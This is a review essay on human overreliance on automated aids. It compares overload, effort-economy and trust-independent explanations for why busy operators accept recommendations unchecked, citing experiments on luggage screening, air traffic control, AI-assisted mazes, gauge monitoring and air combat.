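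In Lehman's experiment, tracking the target and searching the image were both visual and spatial, while the supporting information was visual but verbal. The theory therefore implies that tracking interfered more with searching the image than with reading the supporting information. Yet the participant who scanned the image by quarters kept up the search and left almost no time for reading. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts how much two tasks will interfere but not which one a person will sacrifice. A more basic problem was that Lehman's participants could not look at both screens at once.

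### Screening luggage with a distraction

Phillips and Madhavan, in *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, tested whether the type of distraction changes how people use an automated aid. Eighty-one students, also at Old Dominion University, searched X-ray images of luggage for knives. They practised on 100 bags and returned the next day to screen two blocks of 200, now with an aid that was right 70% of the time. The researchers did not tell them its reliability. Each image appeared for three seconds, then a written message gave the aid's verdict, and the participant decided whether to stop the bag.

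In one block, participants also had a second task. Some read text beside the X-ray image and counted either the word "me" or a particular symbol. Others listened to music and counted either the word "me" or a particular sound. Phillips and Madhavan expected the visual tasks to interfere most, because the symbols were visual and spatial, like the X-ray images, and the text was visual and verbal, like the aid's messages.

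The table shows how often people agreed with each kind of message and how much they trusted the aid, first without the second task and then with it.

| Second task | Agreed with "knife" | Agreed with "no knife" | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for a word | 57.8% → 64.8% | 65.9% → 67.8% | 47.0 → 49.9 |
| Reading for a symbol | 65.9% → 68.2% | 68.9% → 68.6% | 54.0 → 49.3 |
| Listening for a word | 74.0% → 70.3% | 70.2% → 66.8% | 63.5 → 59.8 |
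| Listening for a sound | 64.6% → 71.7% | 69.6% → 70.2% | 46.2 → 50.6 |

Agreement with "knife" messages rose in three of the four groups, which roughly fits the overload view. On average it rose by 4.7 percentage points with the visual tasks and by 1.7 with the auditory ones. But the two auditory tasks had opposite effects, and listening for a sound increased agreement about as much as reading for a word. Reading for a symbol, which had most in common with searching an image, increased it by only 2.3 points. These differing patterns also fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.054 for "knife" messages and 0.062 for "no knife").

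The pattern for trust passed that threshold (p = 0.014), but some of it may have nothing to do with the distractions. The two groups that trusted the aid most without a distraction trusted it less with one, and the two groups that trusted it least trusted it more. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average when researchers measure the same people again. Phillips and Madhavan suggest instead that the symbol task was demanding enough to prevent complacency and make people notice the aid's errors. This is possible, but if a demanding second task can either cause complacency or prevent it, the theory is compatible with almost any result.

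Participants' confidence fits multiple-resource theory better. The visual tasks lowered people's confidence when they overruled the aid from 2.20 to 2.04 on a five-point scale, while the auditory tasks left it about the same. This fits the theory because people who have seen less of a bag have less reason to contradict the aid. Distraction also made people slightly less confident when they agreed with the aid, which would be surprising if distraction had made them trust it more.

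The additional agreement with "knife" messages could have led people to accept more of the aid's errors. Only a fifth of the bags contained a knife. If the aid was equally accurate for bags with and without knives, it would have given 76 "knife" messages in a block of 200 bags, and only 28 would have been right. Its "no knife" messages would have been right 112 times out of 124. Three of the distracted groups therefore became more willing to accept the kind of message that was usually wrong. Phillips and Madhavan do not separate agreement with right messages from agreement with wrong ones, so their results do not show how many more errors people accepted.

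The study is also a weak test of the claim that overload reduces checking. The image was gone by the time the aid's message appeared, so participants could not look at it again. Distraction could affect how well they searched the bag beforehand or how they weighed what they had seen against the message, but not whether they rechecked the image.

### More work and more missed failures

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 participants supervise several automated displays, which had reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants were worse at detecting automation failures when workload was high than when it was low. Everyone worked at both levels, so differences between individuals cannot account for the drop.

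Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws the operator's attention to the display, where she may see that nothing is wrong. A miss gives no alert, so she will discover the problem only if she checks unprompted. The overload view can explain the difference, since a busy person could easily skip these checks, but misses may be harder to catch even for someone with plenty of time. A gap that widened as workload rose would be better evidence for the overload view.

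The eye-tracking results support the view less. Participants divided their attention fairly equally among the displays throughout the experiment, and their detection of failures varied little with reliability. If operators learn where checking wastes effort, participants should have looked less at the display that was right 95% of the time. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people monitoring several automated displays tend by default to trust them as a single system.

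A defender of the overload view could reply that busy operators look less at all the displays, since an equal division of attention does not show how much they looked in total. That is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that people especially neglect the most reliable aid. Neither this experiment nor the one by Parasuraman and colleagues gives that claim much support. Both fit a simpler version of the view, in which other work makes people worse at catching failures and the exact reliability of the automation matters less.

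### People with more attention to spare

If a shortage of attention stops people from checking, those who handle several tasks well should cope better with automation. In *One size fits one*, Greenwell-Barnden, Bender and colleagues (2019) measured people's multitasking ability with pairs of cognitive tasks, then gave them a simulated air traffic control task in which they accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them on to the next, and watched for conflicts between flight paths. Participants also answered questions about the traffic, such as which aircraft was at the same flight level as another.

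Multitasking ability predicted how well people detected conflicts and how much they knew about the traffic. It also affected how automation changed their performance in accepting and handing off aircraft. But automation did not improve conflict detection or knowledge of the traffic at any level of ability. On the simplest overload account, relieving people of some work should free attention for the rest. Here, any relief from the automation seems to have helped only with the routine work.

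*How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) also uses simulated air traffic control, to investigate whether multitasking ability changes the benefits and costs of supervising automation that makes mistakes. Including trust among the outcomes is useful because poor multitaskers might miss more errors either through trusting the automation more or through having less attention to spare. The overload view predicts that they will miss more even when they trust the automation no more than other people do.

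*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) provides the evidence closest to Lehman's problem. It concludes that people's ability to process and use supporting information may depend on how well they can control their attention. This fits Lehman's suspicion that some operators lack the attention needed to read the reasons for a recommendation. However, differences between people are only indirect evidence about load. People who control their attention well may also reason better or try harder, which would help them use supporting information even with a single task and no deadline.

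### Looking and still missing the error

Most of this evidence consists of counts of the failures people detected, and a missed failure does not prove that someone neglected to check. An operator may look directly at a gauge and not take in what it shows. Or she may see the needle move and assume that the automatic system is about to correct it. She may also notice the fault too late to respond because she is busy with the joystick. (Calling any of this complacency also presupposes some standard for how often she should have looked.)

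The comparison with monitoring alone rules out the explanation that the failures were too hard to see. It does not show what people did differently once they had other tasks. They may have looked at the gauges less often, or looked as often but absorbed less.

Parasuraman and Manzey could fairly answer that absorbing less is also a failure of attention, since their theory covers more than where people look. But the distinction matters in practice, because someone who never looks at the image might benefit from a reminder, while someone who looks without taking it in needs fewer competing tasks or a clearer image. The broader version of the theory is also harder to test. If researchers infer inattention from the missed error and then use it to explain the error, their argument is circular.

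Experimenters can avoid this by recording checks separately from detections. For example, they could hide the raw evidence until the participant presses a key to see it, and count the key presses. Pressing a key takes more effort than glancing, which may itself discourage checking, but this method would show whether the participant had sought the evidence before accepting a wrong recommendation.

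### A test with costly errors

With such a record, a researcher could test the view's most distinctive prediction, that adding a second task should reduce checking even when errors are heavily penalized. If people skip checks because they have no attention left, a larger penalty gives them more reason to check without freeing any attention for it.

Suppose participants with no second task check 70% of recommendations when an error loses them one point and 95% when it loses them 20. When they also track a target, they check 30% at the lower penalty. If overload causes the drop, raising the penalty to 20 points should make little difference, perhaps bringing the checking rate to 35%. If the rate rises to 90% and they track the target as well as before, they had attention to spare at the lower penalty. Lehman's experiment could not distinguish these cases, because the lives at risk were imaginary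 and the stakes were the same throughout.

The condition about tracking is essential because people could make additional checks by letting the target drift. An instruction to put tracking first, like Lehman's, may not be enough when the penalty for a wrong answer is large. The experimenter would need to enforce a standard, for instance by ending the trial whenever the target left its box.

A weaker version of the view predicts only that people with more to do will check less at any given penalty. This version is easier to believe, and it is consistent with the drop in detection under high workload. But people deliberately saving effort would also check less as their other work increased, so a drop in checking under load does not by itself show that they had no attention left.

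## The view that skipping the supporting information is a sensible use of time

An operator who accepts a recommendation without checking it may have had enough attention to check but a better use for it. Reading the supporting information takes time, a good aid is usually right, and the other task matters too. On this view, a participant in Lehman's experiment who kept her eyes on the target was saving time and attention. Whether that was sensible depends on how much she was likely to gain by checking.

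### A standard for how often to look

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can fairly call an operator complacent without working out how often she should have looked. Suppose she watches two gauges whose faults are equally serious and last only a few seconds. One develops a fault ten times a day and the other once a month. If she can spare one look a minute, she should give nearly all her looks to the first gauge. She will then probably miss the monthly fault, even though she had no better schedule.

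A missed fault is therefore poor evidence of complacency. Better evidence would be that the operator looked less often than the best schedule required, and for a reliable source that schedule may include very few looks. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Merritt and colleagues similarly report the argument that moving attention from an automated task to a manual one may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable.

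*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates such a standard for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best sampling strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. This complicates the claim that a reliable source needs fewer looks, but the two could be compatible. If a look takes very little attention from other tasks and a missed fault does a lot of harm, it is best to look at every opportunity, whether the automation is good or poor. Reliability matters when each look takes a lot of attention from other tasks.

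The model also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis of complacency. In existing experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so they may still have been learning when to look.

### What people do when time runs short

People who face a time limit can work faster, leave out less important information or switch to a simpler way of deciding. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, investigated when simpler ways are better. They measured the effort of a strategy by counting its elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two. The most laborious strategy they simulated was the weighted additive rule, which multiplies the value of each attribute by the attribute's importance and adds up the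 results for each option. The much shorter lexicographic rule picks the option that is best on the most important attribute and ignores everything else.

Suppose an operator must choose between three vehicles that differ in four attributes, such as speed and fuel. With the weighted additive rule, for each of the 12 entries she reads an importance, reads a value and multiplies the two, which takes 36 steps. Nine additions and two comparisons bring the total to 47. With the lexicographic rule, she reads the four importances, finds the largest, reads the three vehicles' values on that attribute and picks the best, which takes 12 steps. If she has time for only 30 steps, she can finish the lexicographic rule, but with the weighted additive rule she will have scores for two vehicles and none for the third.

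In the simulations by Payne and colleagues, several simple rules were more accurate than the full calculation when time was limited. No single rule did well in every setting, so a person who wants both accuracy and low effort has to choose a rule to suit the setting. In two experiments that traced how people used information, participants largely adapted in this way, including to time pressure.

Accepting an automated recommendation resembles the lexicographic rule, which chooses by the most important attribute, in this case the aid's verdict. If an operator has time for only one piece of information, and the aid is right more often than she is when judging by eye, the verdict is the best one to use.

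Lehman's participants had a deadline, but they also lost something with every second they spent away from the target. *When time is money* (1996) examined this kind of pressure, in which delay reduces the value of a decision. The lexicographic rule again did very well in simulations. People in two experiments generally adapted to the pressure, but did less well when features of the situation called for different responses. Those who aimed for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those who aimed to save effort, presumably because they kept deliberating after the loss from delay outweighed the gain in accuracy. If so, telling a busy operator to be as accurate as possible could make her results worse.

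### Mazes with an AI's help

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning to AI advice. They propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task, including checking an AI's suggestion, against what they stand to gain. They define "overreliance" as accepting wrong suggestions, whatever the person's attitude to the AI.

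Online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so this supporting information, unlike Lehman's lines of text, could expose an error.

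People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. The highlighted route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions in mazes of 50 by 50, where following the route saved the most work.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers replaced the highlighting with written directions, such as "left, left, up", people accepted more wrong suggestions, about as many as people given no explanation. Checking the directions meant tracing them through the maze one step at a time. None of the 15 people shown a route that turned blue after it crossed a wall accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people seldom accept advice when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

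The experiment most useful to this view changed only the reward. The 114 participants received one cent for each large maze they solved correctly in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Each half had eight mazes, so the maximum bonus was eight cents in one and $4 in the other, which equaled their basic pay for the whole session. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, so they could evidently have caught some of the errors they let through for one cent.

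A difference in trust is an unlikely explanation, because the same people used the same AI at both bonus levels and got no feedback during this phase that might have changed their opinion of it. But each person saw only four wrong suggestions, and nobody had a second task. The result shows that people with nothing else to do sometimes save effort on checking, though it leaves open whether people who are also tracking a target have any spare effort to put into checking.

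Another experiment measured how much people would give up for an explanation. Seventy-six people repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The lower offer rose or fell after each choice. Participants gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions, and about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in the medium mazes than in the small ones.

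Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that accepting wrong advice is a strategic choice. "Strategic" may suggest more deliberation than they intend, since they also say that people weigh the costs and benefits subconsciously. People may respond to a reward out of habit or mood, without comparing the options.

### The value of a check

Whether a check is worth making depends on its expected gain. Suppose there are two possible answers and an operator who skips the check accepts the recommendation. If the aid's reliability is *r*, its advice is wrong with probability 1 − *r*. A check catches such an error with probability *c* and avoids the loss *L* from a wrong decision, so the expected gain is (1 − *r*) × *c* × *L*.

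Checking can also do harm. The advice is right with probability *r*, and a check may then lead the operator to overturn it by mistake. If this happens with probability *f*, the expected loss is *r* × *f* × *L*. Finally, the check takes time that she could have used for something else. If *k* is the cost of that time, the value of a check is:

(1 − *r*) × *c* × *L* − *r* × *f* × *L* − *k*

The table compares two hypothetical checks. A careful check catches 60% of wrong advice and overturns 5% of correct advice, while a hurried check catches 40% and overturns 10%.

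| Check | Reliability | Wrong advice caught, per 100 checks | Right advice overturned, per 100 checks | Value of one check, before *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 6 | 4.5 | +0.015*L* |
| Careful | 60% | 24 | 3 | +0.21*L* |
| Hurried | 90% | 4 | 9 | −0.05*L* |
| Hurried | 60% | 16 | 6 | +0.10*L* |

When the aid is 90% accurate, 100 careful checks prevent a net of only 1.5 errors, and 100 hurried checks add a net of five. When the aid is 60% accurate, both kinds of check reduce errors. Even if the time spent checking doesn't matter, a check is worthwhile only when the aid's accuracy, *r*, is below *c*/(*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of wrong recommendations the check corrects and *f* is the share of correct ones it wrongly overturns. This threshold is about 92% for the careful check and 80% for the hurried one.

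Time pressure therefore discourages checking by making each second more valuable, which raises *k*, and by making the check worse. An operator might check a 90% accurate aid when she has time but follow it unchecked when she is rushed, even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

The hurried check makes the operator's decisions worse only because she acts on it. Out of 100 hurried checks of the 90% aid, 13 will lead her to disagree with it, and the aid will be wrong in only four of those cases. She would do better to follow the aid even when she disagrees with it. But then the check takes time without affecting her decision, so she might as well spend that time watching the target.

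The stakes determine whether a small gain in accuracy is worth the time. If an error loses a user 100 points and the time for a careful check is worth three points, she should check the 60%-accurate aid, where checking gains 21 points on average, but not the 90%-accurate aid, where it gains 1.5. If an error loses her 1,000 points, checking the 90%-accurate aid gains 15 points on average, so she should check both.

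For Lehman's participants, reading the lines and searching the image were separate checks with different values. Reading the lines had a value of −*k*, because the lines never contradicted the verdict and so *c* and *f* were both zero. The highlighted routes in the mazes had a higher value because they made errors easier to catch and checking quicker.

Searching the image could be worthwhile, depending on the aid's accuracy. If a participant judges 80% of images correctly by eye and always goes by her own judgement, *c* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2. She makes 10 more errors per 100 images than she would by following the 90% aid, but 20 fewer than she would by following the 60% aid. To save time sensibly, such a participant should have followed the better aid and relied on her own judgement with the worse one.

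### Operators who do not know the reliability

The formula requires a value for *r*, which operators seldom have. Lehman's participants were given a figure and constant feedback, but people at work may learn about an error much later or never.

Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and the operator believes it is right 95% of the time. She calculates that carefully checking 100 recommendations would add nearly two errors overall, because she would sometimes reject correct ones, so she skips the checks. In fact, they would prevent eight errors overall. Her reasoning is sensible but starts from a false belief about the aid's accuracy, and if her trust reflects that belief, she overtrusts the aid. Saving effort and overtrust can therefore both be part of the explanation for why she skips the checks.

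A run of luck can easily lead people to believe that skipping the supporting information is sensible. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015. The track workers had earlier walked back from their work site unharmed while trains were running, so they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch. The incident involved no automated aid, but an operator who accepts several recommendations without incident could reason the same way.

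The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work the article discusses, would replace the label "complacency" with two questions, whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, whether they chose to accept it. For automated advice, this is close to asking whether the operator misjudged *r* or judged it correctly and still decided not to check.

A defender of the economy view can reply that a sensible operator would check now and then to find out how good the aid is. The formula omits this benefit because it counts only each check's effect on a single decision. If the operator later learns whether 20 recommendations were correct, she will find on average one error with an aid that is 95% accurate and four with one that is 80% accurate. This rough estimate may be enough to change her policy for the next thousand recommendations. The benefit is largest when the aid is unfamiliar or after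 a change in, for example, the weather or the software.

### Errors that cluster in hard cases

An aid's average reliability can also mislead an operator who knows it exactly. Suppose a 90% aid is right on 97.5% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones, and that 20 images in every 100 are foggy. Careful checks of all 100 would prevent 1.5 errors, as before. Careful checks of only the foggy images would prevent 4.2 errors with a fifth of the effort, since checks of the clear images introduce more errors than they prevent.

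The example probably overstates the operator's accuracy, since fog that makes the aid less accurate is likely to make her own checks worse too. If she can manage only hurried checks on the 20 foggy images, she prevents two errors, which is still better than checking every image carefully.

This is a real objection to abandoning all checks because an aid performs well on average. But skipping the supporting information is still a sensible use of time if operators can recognise the hard cases. They can easily see fog, but other difficulties may be detectable only by the machine. In those cases, supporting information that varies from case to case, such as an estimate of the aid's uncertainty, could show the operator where a check is worthwhile. Skipping that information would be a much worse way to save time than skipping Lehman's stock sentences.

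### Losses that fall on someone else

The formula also doesn't specify whose loss *L* represents. The operator spends the time, but a patient or a passenger may suffer most of the harm. Suppose a wrong decision loses the operator 20 points and someone else 980, and a careful check of a 90% aid takes time worth one point to her. The check reduces her expected loss by only 0.3 points, so she gains by skipping it, even though it would reduce their combined expected loss by 15 points.

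The operator is then saving time sensibly for herself, but she is still complacent because she checks less often than the full stakes call for. Knowing more about the aid would not change her decision. An employer could do more by making checks quicker or by no longer rewarding speed alone. Moray and Inagaki's point about system design seems most persuasive here, since the operator did not choose the incentives or the number of tasks.

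In this argument, "sensible" means only that skipping the information serves the goals the person is acting on. A clinician who skips a check to finish early may be acting sensibly in this sense, but she has still put her own time ahead of a patient's safety and is responsible for that choice.

### Skipping checks that would pay

People might also skip checks that would benefit them by their own standards. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment that varied an automated system's reliability. People detected more of the system's failures when it was less reliable, as the view that they use their time sensibly predicts. But even at low reliability, they detected fewer failures than when they did the task manually. Checks are most valuable when the system is poor, so this shortfall is hard to explain as a sensible use of time unless the checks also took a lot of time or effort.

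*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* found that people discriminated better with a decision aid than without one, but fell far short of the best possible use of it, whichever format the aid used to express its judgements. In a comparison of aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, the more reliable aids helped people more, yet performance came closest to the optimum with the least reliable one. This may be because a poor aid can improve performance only slightly, so little is lost by using it badly. Such inefficiency may come from overruling a good aid too often rather than from failing to check it.

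The economy view requires people to check more when checking takes less time or effort or brings more benefit, even if they don't calculate the trade-off perfectly. The maze experiments suggest that people sometimes do this. A more serious problem is that the view could be made to fit any rate of checking, because someone can always find values of *L* and *k* that make that rate optimal. The view can be tested only if researchers fix those values before they look at what people did.

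### Telling economy from overload

Adding a second task cannot separate the two explanations, since both predict that people will check less. Peron (2007), in *The effects of task demands and cognitive resources on information acquisition*, makes a related criticism of the wider theory that people trade effort against accuracy. She argues that the theory does not adequately distinguish between different sources of demand.

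To test this view, experimenters should hold the load constant and vary the aid's reliability and the stakes. If people know how reliable each aid is, those who skip the supporting information to save time would check an aid that is right 60% of the time more than one that is right 90% of the time, whereas those with no attention left would check both equally little.

Raising the stakes is informative only when the available check is good enough. Suppose that under load an operator can manage only the hurried check in the table. With the 90% aid, that check increases errors, so a sensible operator should not act on it however large the penalty, and her refusal to check would look just like overload. With the 60% aid, the same check is worth 0.10*L*. If the time it takes is worth one point, she should skip it when the penalty for an error is five points and make it when the penalty is 100.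 The experimenter should therefore use the weaker aid when varying the stakes, and should first measure how well people judge the images under the same load without advice.

According to an online demonstration by the Cognitive Dynamics Lab, people should check the supporting information more often when their main task takes longer, provided that look-up time stays the same, because each look-up then uses a smaller share of the total time. On the overload view, people should check less if the main task takes longer because it is more demanding. Measuring how often people check during such a task could provide another test.

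Both explanations could be partly right. A second task might leave an operator able to check only three recommendations in ten, and she might choose the three most worth checking. Researchers would then need to record which recommendations she checks as well as how many. The number she checks when the stakes are high shows roughly how much checking her workload allows. If she works with two aids at once, the way she divides her checks between them shows whether she checks where it is most useful.

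The existing evidence on that split gives little support to the economy view. Foroughi and colleagues' participants looked about equally at displays of quite different reliability. Equal looking need not be a mistake by the standard in the *Sampling Model*, because the best rate of looking may be the same at every reliability. But that defence works only if looking was a small burden compared with making an error in their task. In that case, participants who were economising well should have missed fewer failures than they did as the workload rose.

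## The view that busy operators follow automation without trusting it

The overload and economy views explain why a busy operator doesn't read the reasons behind a recommendation, but neither depends on her opinion of the aid. On a third view, a heavy workload makes her follow the aid more without trusting it more, and she may even trust it less. If this is right, "overtrust" is the wrong name for the effect, and training her to be more sceptical would help little because she is already sceptical.

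A busy operator can trust an aid less and still follow it more, because she decides by comparing the aid with her own judgement, and load can lower her confidence in both. Suppose an operator whose only task is to spot tanks in images thinks she is right 80% of the time and the aid 75%. When they disagree, she relies on her own judgement. Then she has to track a target as well. She can only glance at the images, and puts her own accuracy at 60%. She also lowers her estimate of the aid's accuracy to 70%, but she now follows it whenever they disagree.

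The view therefore claims that load makes operators accept more automated recommendations without raising their trust in the automation. Most of the relevant experiments test only whether load raises trust.

### Harder tracking and lower trust

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) had people track a target with a joystick while a signalling system helped them watch a set of engine gauges. The system was 70% reliable throughout. When the target needed more frequent correction, participants looked at the gauges less and reported less trust in the system. They gave lower ratings to its performance and its process (how it works), but not to its designers' purpose.

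These participants looked less and also reported less trust, which is evidence against treating a lack of checking as a sign of overtrust. If they had stopped looking because they trusted the system, they should have reported high trust. The joystick task probably drew their eyes away, regardless of what they thought of the signals.

It is less clear why trust fell. Karpinsky and colleagues' analysis suggested that load lowered trust, which in turn reduced looking, but only in their first experiment and not their second. That would also be strange, since distrust normally gives people a reason to look more. Perhaps the busy participants saw too little of the system to judge it fairly. An operator who looks up only when a warning comes on misses the long stretches in which the "normal" light is correct. If 30% of the warnings are false, the system will seem worse to that operator than it is.

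### The threat of a repeat session

Participants in such an experiment lose nothing by doing badly. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, repeated the task with 40 people and told half of them that poor performance would mean doing the experiment again, a threat they did not carry out. Everyone did one 20-minute block with easy tracking and one with hard tracking.

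In the group without the threat, performance-based trust was lower when tracking was hard, as Karpinsky and colleagues had found, but in the group with the threat it was higher when tracking was hard. *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes the earlier experiment as showing that load lowers trust only when people perceive high risk. The earlier paper's scores and title contradict that description.

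The evidence for a rise in trust is thin. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times as likely the data are under one model as under another. The factor was 4.6 in favour of a model in which the threat changed the effect of load, compared with one in which it did not. But the factor for a rise in trust within the threatened group was only 1.9, and the factor for a fall in the other group was 0.75, which slightly favours no change. So the two groups probably responded to load differently, but it is uncertain whether trust rose in one or fell in the other.

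The harder tracking task may not have added much load, either. Participants rated their workload at 51.7 with hard tracking and 49.8 with easy tracking, on a scale that runs to 126, and they spent about as much time looking at the gauges in both conditions. When they looked away from the gauges, they returned to the tracking display 46% of the time with hard tracking and 41% with easy tracking, which was the clearest sign of load in their eye movements.

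If the rise in trust is real, it is the only result in this series that looks like load producing overtrust, since the system had not improved. Perhaps people who need a good result and can't watch the gauges closely prefer to trust the system that watches for them. Risk does not raise trust in general, though. In a driving experiment, *How Can I Trust You*, average trust in the automation was 3.77 on a high-risk drive and 5.72 on a low-risk one. Those drivers had good reason to doubt the automation because the danger lay in the situation it had to handle, whereas a threat to repeat a session gives operators no reason to doubt the system.

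### Which task comes first

Load might also lower trust by changing which task people treat as important. Sato (2020) tested this by giving participants different priorities in a master's thesis, *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation*, and the 2022 paper is the published version. Participants tracked a target, managed fuel and watched the gauges, again with a 70% reliable signalling system. One group had to track better than they had in practice. The other group, in the "equal priority" condition, had to meet a tracking standard below their practice performance, which left them free to attend to all the tasks.

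The table gives performance-based trust in both of Sato's experiments, on a scale from 5 to 60.

| Condition | Easy tracking | Hard tracking |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of a repeat session | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of a repeat session | 45.2 | 48.5 |
| Relaxed tracking target ("equal priority") | 45.5 | 40.4 |
| Strict tracking target | 42.8 | 42.8 |

Harder tracking lowered trust in the group with the relaxed target (a fairly strong Bayes factor of 16.6) but did not change it in the group with the strict target. Sato and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought load lowered trust by leading people to put tracking first.

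The eye movements make the result harder to explain. Hard tracking reduced the share of time people spent looking at the gauges from 13% to 11%, with no substantial evidence that the drop differed between the groups. The group with the strict target looked at the gauges less overall (10% of the time, against 14%), but there was no evidence that this group trusted the system less. If seeing less of a system were enough to lower trust in it, this group should have trusted it least. Sato and colleagues suggest that the strict target kept people from shifting any attention to the signalling system, so a higher load could not reduce that attention further. Alternatively, people who knew tracking came first may have blamed that priority, rather than the system, for what they missed on the gauges.

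These experiments provide little evidence on whether busy people follow the system more. The closest measure is how often participants responded wrongly to a false warning, for example by "correcting" a gauge that was working normally. Both of Sato's experiments found moderate evidence against any effect of load on these errors. The measure is rough because any wrong button counted, but it gives no sign that participants accepted more bad warnings when tracking was hard. The series does offer some support for the claim that load can lower trust.

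### Two reasons for looking away

Other work from the same laboratory seems at first to contradict this. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people with higher performance-based trust looked at the automated task less. *Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) followed 75 people over three sessions with a 70% reliable signalling system. Their performance-based trust rose over that time, and they looked at the gauges less.

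Fewer looks went with more trust in these two analyses, but with less trust when Karpinsky and colleagues made tracking harder. These findings can both be true because people look away for different reasons. For example, two operators might each spend 10% of their time looking at the gauges. One has used the system for three sessions and thinks more looks would be wasted. The other thinks poorly of the system but is too busy with the tracking task to check the gauges more often. An eye tracker would record the same figure for both, which is a problem for the common practice of treating more looks as a sign of less trust, described in the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*.

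The rise in trust over three sessions could be an improvement if people began by trusting the system too little. Sato, Chancey and Yamani think that repeated exposure may help people calibrate their trust to what the system can do. As in Lehman's experiment, trust scores alone cannot distinguish better calibration from overtrust.

The pattern of looking may be more informative than the amount. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, reanalysed eye movements from people who were tracking, watching gauges and answering radio messages. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict where someone will look next. It is the average of −Σ *p* log₂ *p* across the areas of the display, where *p* is the probability of moving from one area to each of the others, and each area is weighted by how often the person looks at it. The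 entropy is zero if an operator always looks from the tracking display to the gauges and back, and one bit if her next look is always equally likely to go to either of two places.

Hard tracking lowered average gaze entropy from 0.23 to 0.19, meaning that gaze became more predictable. But people who received 16 radio messages in a 20-minute block had higher entropy than those who received four (0.22 versus 0.19). These two ways of making an operator busier had opposite effects on gaze, so load may not have a single effect on trust.

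Cui and colleagues did not report trust, but Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, found that people with more random gaze had higher performance-based trust. Together, the two results fit the idea that hard tracking narrows people's looking and lowers their trust. By the same reasoning, frequent radio messages ought to raise trust, which would be worth testing. But the link between gaze and trust is only a correlation, and it fits poorly with the finding that trusting people look at the gauges less. When tracking already takes most of people's attention, looking at the gauges less would normally make their gaze more predictable.

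### Recommendations that people had reason to doubt

Evidence for the other claim, that load raises acceptance, comes from a simulation of air combat. *In Automation We Trust* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) cites Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) for the finding that higher workload goes with more reliance on automation. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a thesis that Biros supervised, appears to describe the same experiment in full.

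In Daly's experiment, forty Air Force graduate students and officer cadets directed aircraft against an enemy force. The system recommended how to use each aircraft. Participants could accept a recommendation with one click, or accept all the current ones at once from a menu, while directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse. Half the participants read a briefing that said an attack had recently disabled the system and that its recommendations might no longer be reliable. Within each group, half the participants had to deal with about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy forces as the other half, which left ten people in each of the four conditions.

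| Briefing | Load | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| Normal | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Suspect system | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Suspect system | High | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning lowered both trust and acceptance. Among people who had read it, those with the higher load accepted recommendations at a rate 20 percentage points higher, although their trust was, if anything, slightly lower. This is the clearest case of people following automation more without trusting it more. Load made almost no difference to people who had no reason to doubt the system.

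Daly concluded that load changes how much people's trust in automation affects their use of it. The difference between his two suspicious groups was statistically significant, but his conclusion also requires load to have affected suspicious participants more than the others. A calculation from his published figures puts that difference in effect just short of significance (p ≈ 0.055), which is still suggestive with ten people per group.

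Daly thinks the busier participants may have lost track of the situation and turned to automation to keep a feeling of control. A simpler explanation, from the economy view, is that someone directing two and a half times as many aircraft gains much more from replacing three clicks with one, and might accept a doubtful recommendation because the alternative is no order at all. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither requires the busier participants to trust the automation more.

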